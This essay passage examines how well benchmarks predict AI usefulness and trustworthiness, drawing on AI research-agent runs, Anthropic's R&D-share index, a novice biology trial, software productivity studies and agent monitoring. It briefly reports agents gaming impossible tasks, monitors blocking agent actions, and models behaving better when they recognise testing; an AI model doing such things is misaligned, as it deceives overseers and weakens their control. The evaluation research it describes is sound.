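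The harness probably doesn't explain the result, because GPT-5.6 Sol made most of the same mistakes when it was run on one of the questions in OpenAI's own harness. The instructions may explain part of it. The agents had to produce a paper and couldn't just report that they had failed, which may have pushed them towards papers with negative results. In the impossible programming tasks described earlier, giving GPT-5 an accepted way to stop changed its behaviour a great deal.

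The study's coauthors had full records of the runs but still disagreed about what the agents lacked. Some saw a lack of creativity, while others saw poor reasoning or an inability to let go of an early conclusion. Both papers also exceeded the page limit, which was a failure to follow instructions. Anyone building a benchmark of research judgement would have to decide which of these failings to count.

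### How much of the research a model leads

Benchmarks of research skill also don't measure how much research AI does in practice, as *Measuring AI R&D Automation* points out. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February.

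Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes how Anthropic examined internal work records, including Slack messages, and rated the work on a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works with no human in the loop). Claude "leads" at AL4, where it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was rated AL3 or above, meaning Claude at least collaborated, and none was rated AL5.

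These figures are compatible with the rejection of the two papers. A person can decide which experiment is worth running and leave Claude to build it, run it and report the results. Claude would then lead most of the work, while the person supplied the judgement that the agents in the shadow evaluations lacked.

The main weakness of the index is that Anthropic's own models made the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work. If the raters had wrongly put 5% of ordinary work at AL4, the index would have been about 5% in February, but it was below 1%. Such errors therefore can't explain most of the rise unless the raters or the records changed after February. The records may well have changed, because agents that do more of the work probably also write more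 of the descriptions of it.

The index also can't show how much work Claude has taken over from people. Suppose a team that used to do 100 tasks a month still does them in the same way, but now also has Claude lead 35 tasks that nobody would have bothered with before. Claude leads 35 of 135 tasks, or 26%, although it has replaced no human work. Whether the extra tasks speed up research depends on how useful they are.

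Researchers can report how much AI speeds up their work, but they have to guess how fast they would have worked without it. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes a reported fourfold gain and offers a low-confidence guess of about 1.55 times. Gains of these two sizes would have very different consequences, and no benchmark score can show which estimate is right.

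Globaia reports that between August and October 2026, METR had access to Anthropic's internal data, interviews with its staff and benchmark scores for its unreleased models. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up.

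METR still relied partly on benchmarks. Zvi Mowshowitz's account, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, cites faster progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index among the evidence. Inside access helped METR judge what was causing the progress, but outsiders can't check most of that reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so readers rely heavily on METR's judgement.

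### Novices in a biology laboratory

A randomized trial gives the best estimate of what would have happened without AI, because it assigns access to AI at random. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports such a trial. It tested whether language models would help 153 people with little or no laboratory experience do laboratory work that simulates making a virus from its genetic sequence.

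They gave 77 participants access to leading language models and the internet, and 76 access to the internet alone. Everyone worked without human guidance in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The people who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

Four of the people with language models (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of those without them (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have more than doubled the success rate or cut it by about three-quarters.

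The trial was too small because the tasks proved harder than expected. The team had planned for success rates of about 19% without the models and 40% with them. At the rates it found, an ordinary two-sided test would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%.

Other results suggest that the models helped a little. On the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people succeeded with the models and 55.3% without them (p = 0.059). When the team divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Like partial credit in cyber ranges, counting steps shows progress that the final success rate misses. The team later combined the tasks and estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished,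 so it deserves less weight than the planned one.

The same generation of models had done very well on biology benchmarks. Hong and colleagues cite work in which leading models outperformed experts on tests of biological knowledge, laboratory protocols and troubleshooting. They used such scores to choose the models for the trial. Anyone using those scores to predict how much the models would help a novice would probably have expected a bigger effect.

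The benchmarks may still have measured the models' knowledge correctly. Experts wrote many of the questions in technical language, and the model answered them by itself. In the laboratory, a novice had to know what to ask, notice a wrong answer and carry out the procedure by hand. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences or recommended the wrong materials, errors an expert might have spotted. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, probably because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe.

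The result is only weak evidence about the models of late 2026. The trial ran from June to August 2025 with models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 became available only towards the end. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, and people may have become better at using them. The participants had only four hours of training in using language models and no access to them outside the sessions, so a determined person could have got more out of even the 2025 models.

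### From code to finished software

When evaluators can't run a randomized trial, they can use company and website records to see what changed when people started using AI. Software is a good case because they can follow the work from the first line of code to a program that somebody uses.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. Output was measured by the number of merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that the company has accepted. The study used records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

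Pull requests per active developer rose by a factor of 2.09, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Some of this increase might have happened without AI. To estimate AI's share, He et al. compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change over the same months for coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Their preferred estimate is that AI, at the level of use in April 2026, multiplied output by 1.46.

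Developers chose when to start and how much to use AI, so even this comparison may not isolate AI's effect. Two other methods gave gains of 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the usual 5% level. These methods average over the period after adoption and compare each adopter only with people who hadn't yet started. He and colleagues argue that they underestimate an effect that grows with practice. That is reasonable, but the size of the gain then depends on which method one trusts.

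The team found little sign that the public target led developers to inflate the number of pull requests. The typical pull request got bigger, so developers weren't just splitting their work, and extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. But the number of pull requests doesn't reflect the extra work for reviewers. The load per reviewer doubled, and the share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share of changes that the company later reversed didn't rise, which is some evidence that quality held up, though hidden faults may take longer to appear.

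Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. They matched each person who started using an AI tool with a similarly active user from a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

| Measure of output | Level after adoption, relative to no AI |
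|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces. More new apps appeared in most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any. The new apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them.

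Their explanation is that people still have to do some of the work between writing code and releasing a program, and that more code is a poor substitute for that work. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where zero would mean that extra code can't make up for missing human effort at all. In a simplified version with one stage and equal weights, output is

Y = (½C⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

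Here C is the amount of code and H is the human effort spent reviewing and releasing it, both relative to their starting levels. If C rises to 2.8 and H stays at 1, Y rises to only 1.24. Even with unlimited code, Y couldn't exceed 1.26. A test of coding skill would measure the rise in C but not the limit that H imposes.

The estimates leave out software that companies use only internally, and the adopters may have differed from their matches in ways the researchers couldn't see. *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026) gives a much smaller effect, estimating that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States but raised developers' quarterly output by only 3.6%. The two teams used different measures and studied different groups of tools, so the figures don't contradict each other, but the claim that "AI makes programmers more productive" means little without a stated measure.

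### Trustworthiness

Suppose a law firm gives an AI agent access to its clients' files. The partners can test whether it refuses to email a file to a stranger or open a folder that is off limits. They also need it to behave well when a client's relative calls with a plausible story, or when two partners give conflicting orders. They can add situations like these to a test once somebody has thought of them, but they also have to trust the agent in situations that nobody at the firm has imagined.

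Tests of instruction following and reward hacking have less of this problem, because their makers usually know the rule or the shortcut in advance. Both can provide evidence about trustworthiness, but only for situations like those tested.

Even if tests covered 99.9% of the tasks an agent will do, and somehow proved that it never misbehaves on any of them, the other 0.1% would still amount to 1,000 tasks in every million. The tests would put no limit on how often the agent misbehaves on those. The untested tasks are also likely to be unusual, so good behaviour on the tested ones is a poor guide to them.

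Records of real use can reveal situations that no test maker listed. In August 2026, Anthropic's monitoring system checked more than a billion decisions by its research and engineering agents and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 in total, according to Mint. This rate depends on what the monitor counts as dangerous, so it doesn't measure how trustworthy the agents are. But people can read the blocked cases to learn what the agents tried to do. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people saw about 50 of them.

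An auditor with inside access can check whether such a system misses serious cases, and whether the company's conclusions follow from its evidence. METR (2026) checked the conclusions in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which cited a survey of staff about how they used Anthropic's models. METR judged that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its size, framing and coarse questions, and that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. A reader who saw only the survey's results couldn't have made these judgments.

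Audits are also limited, because an auditor usually sees one company at one point in time and depends on that company for access. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organizations work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. This should make selective disclosure harder, but the evaluators could still miss a kind of misbehaviour that nobody is looking for.

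Expert judgement seems more useful for explaining what happened than for predicting it. Before Kirgis and colleagues ran their agents, 9 of 11 coauthors expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix, but the agents completed the engineering. In a survey before the biology trial, experts and skilled forecasters predicted success rates of 12% without language models and 27% with them. Hong and colleagues found that the actual rates were 6.6% without and 5.2% with. By contrast, the reviewers of the agents' papers identified specific faults in the data and reasoning, and other experts can check those faults.

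### When a rough proxy is good enough

Trials and field studies come closer to measuring what people care about, but they are slow. The study by He and colleagues needed 28 months of records. Hong and colleagues needed a laboratory and 153 paid volunteers, and published their results six months after the trial ended. Experts need days to review a single AI-written paper properly, which is why Kirgis and colleagues studied only two.

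Benchmarks go out of date too. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) observes that tests meant to challenge models for years become saturated within months. Until then, an evaluator can run the same benchmark on a new model the day it comes out and compare the result with those of older models, whereas nobody can repeat an eight-week laboratory trial for every release.

Defenders of benchmarks can therefore reply that a score doesn't have to measure the property itself, because a rough proxy may be enough to show which of two models is better or whether models are improving. An outdoor thermometer doesn't measure how cold a walker will feel, but it still helps the walker choose a coat.

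How well this works depends on how closely the proxy follows the property. If r is the correlation between them across models, and both follow a normal distribution, the chance that the higher-scoring of two randomly chosen models is really the better one is

½ + arcsin(r)/π

The chance is 60% when r = 0.3, 75% when r = 0.7 and 86% when r = 0.9. It increases with the gap between the two scores.

Customers usually choose among the leading models, whose scores tend to be close. Suppose the correlation r is 0.9 across all models, but the leading models' scores are only a quarter as spread out. Among those models, the correlation falls to about 0.46, and the higher-scoring of two models is the better one only about 65% of the time. A benchmark that separates this year's models from last year's well can therefore still be a poor way to choose between this year's best two.

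Some evidence suggests that proxies for capability do follow real use. In Anthropic's data on how people use Claude, success fell as tasks took humans longer, the same pattern that METR and AISI find in their time-horizon tests. The GitHub data also support a modest version of this claim. Every measure of output rose with AI, so anyone using lines of code to predict releases would have been right that they would increase but badly wrong about how much.

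A proxy is much less reliable once developers work to raise it, as some did with IFEval scores. It can also keep rising while the outcome stays the same if something else limits the outcome, such as the time people have to review code or a novice's skill with a pipette.

Rough proxies are hardest to defend when they are used to measure trustworthiness. OpenAI and AISI ranked GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol in opposite orders, so neither ranking can be treated as a measure of overall trustworthiness. A model that recognizes it is being tested could also score higher without being more trustworthy.

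Occasional trials could show whether a capability benchmark is still a useful proxy for how much models help people in practice. If researchers repeated the biology trial with 2026 models and more participants, they could compare the change in novices' success with the change in the models' benchmark scores. If both rose a lot, the next rise in scores would be better evidence that models had become more helpful to novices. If the scores rose but novices did no better, the benchmark would still measure what models know about biology, but it would be a poor guide to how much they help novices in a laboratory.
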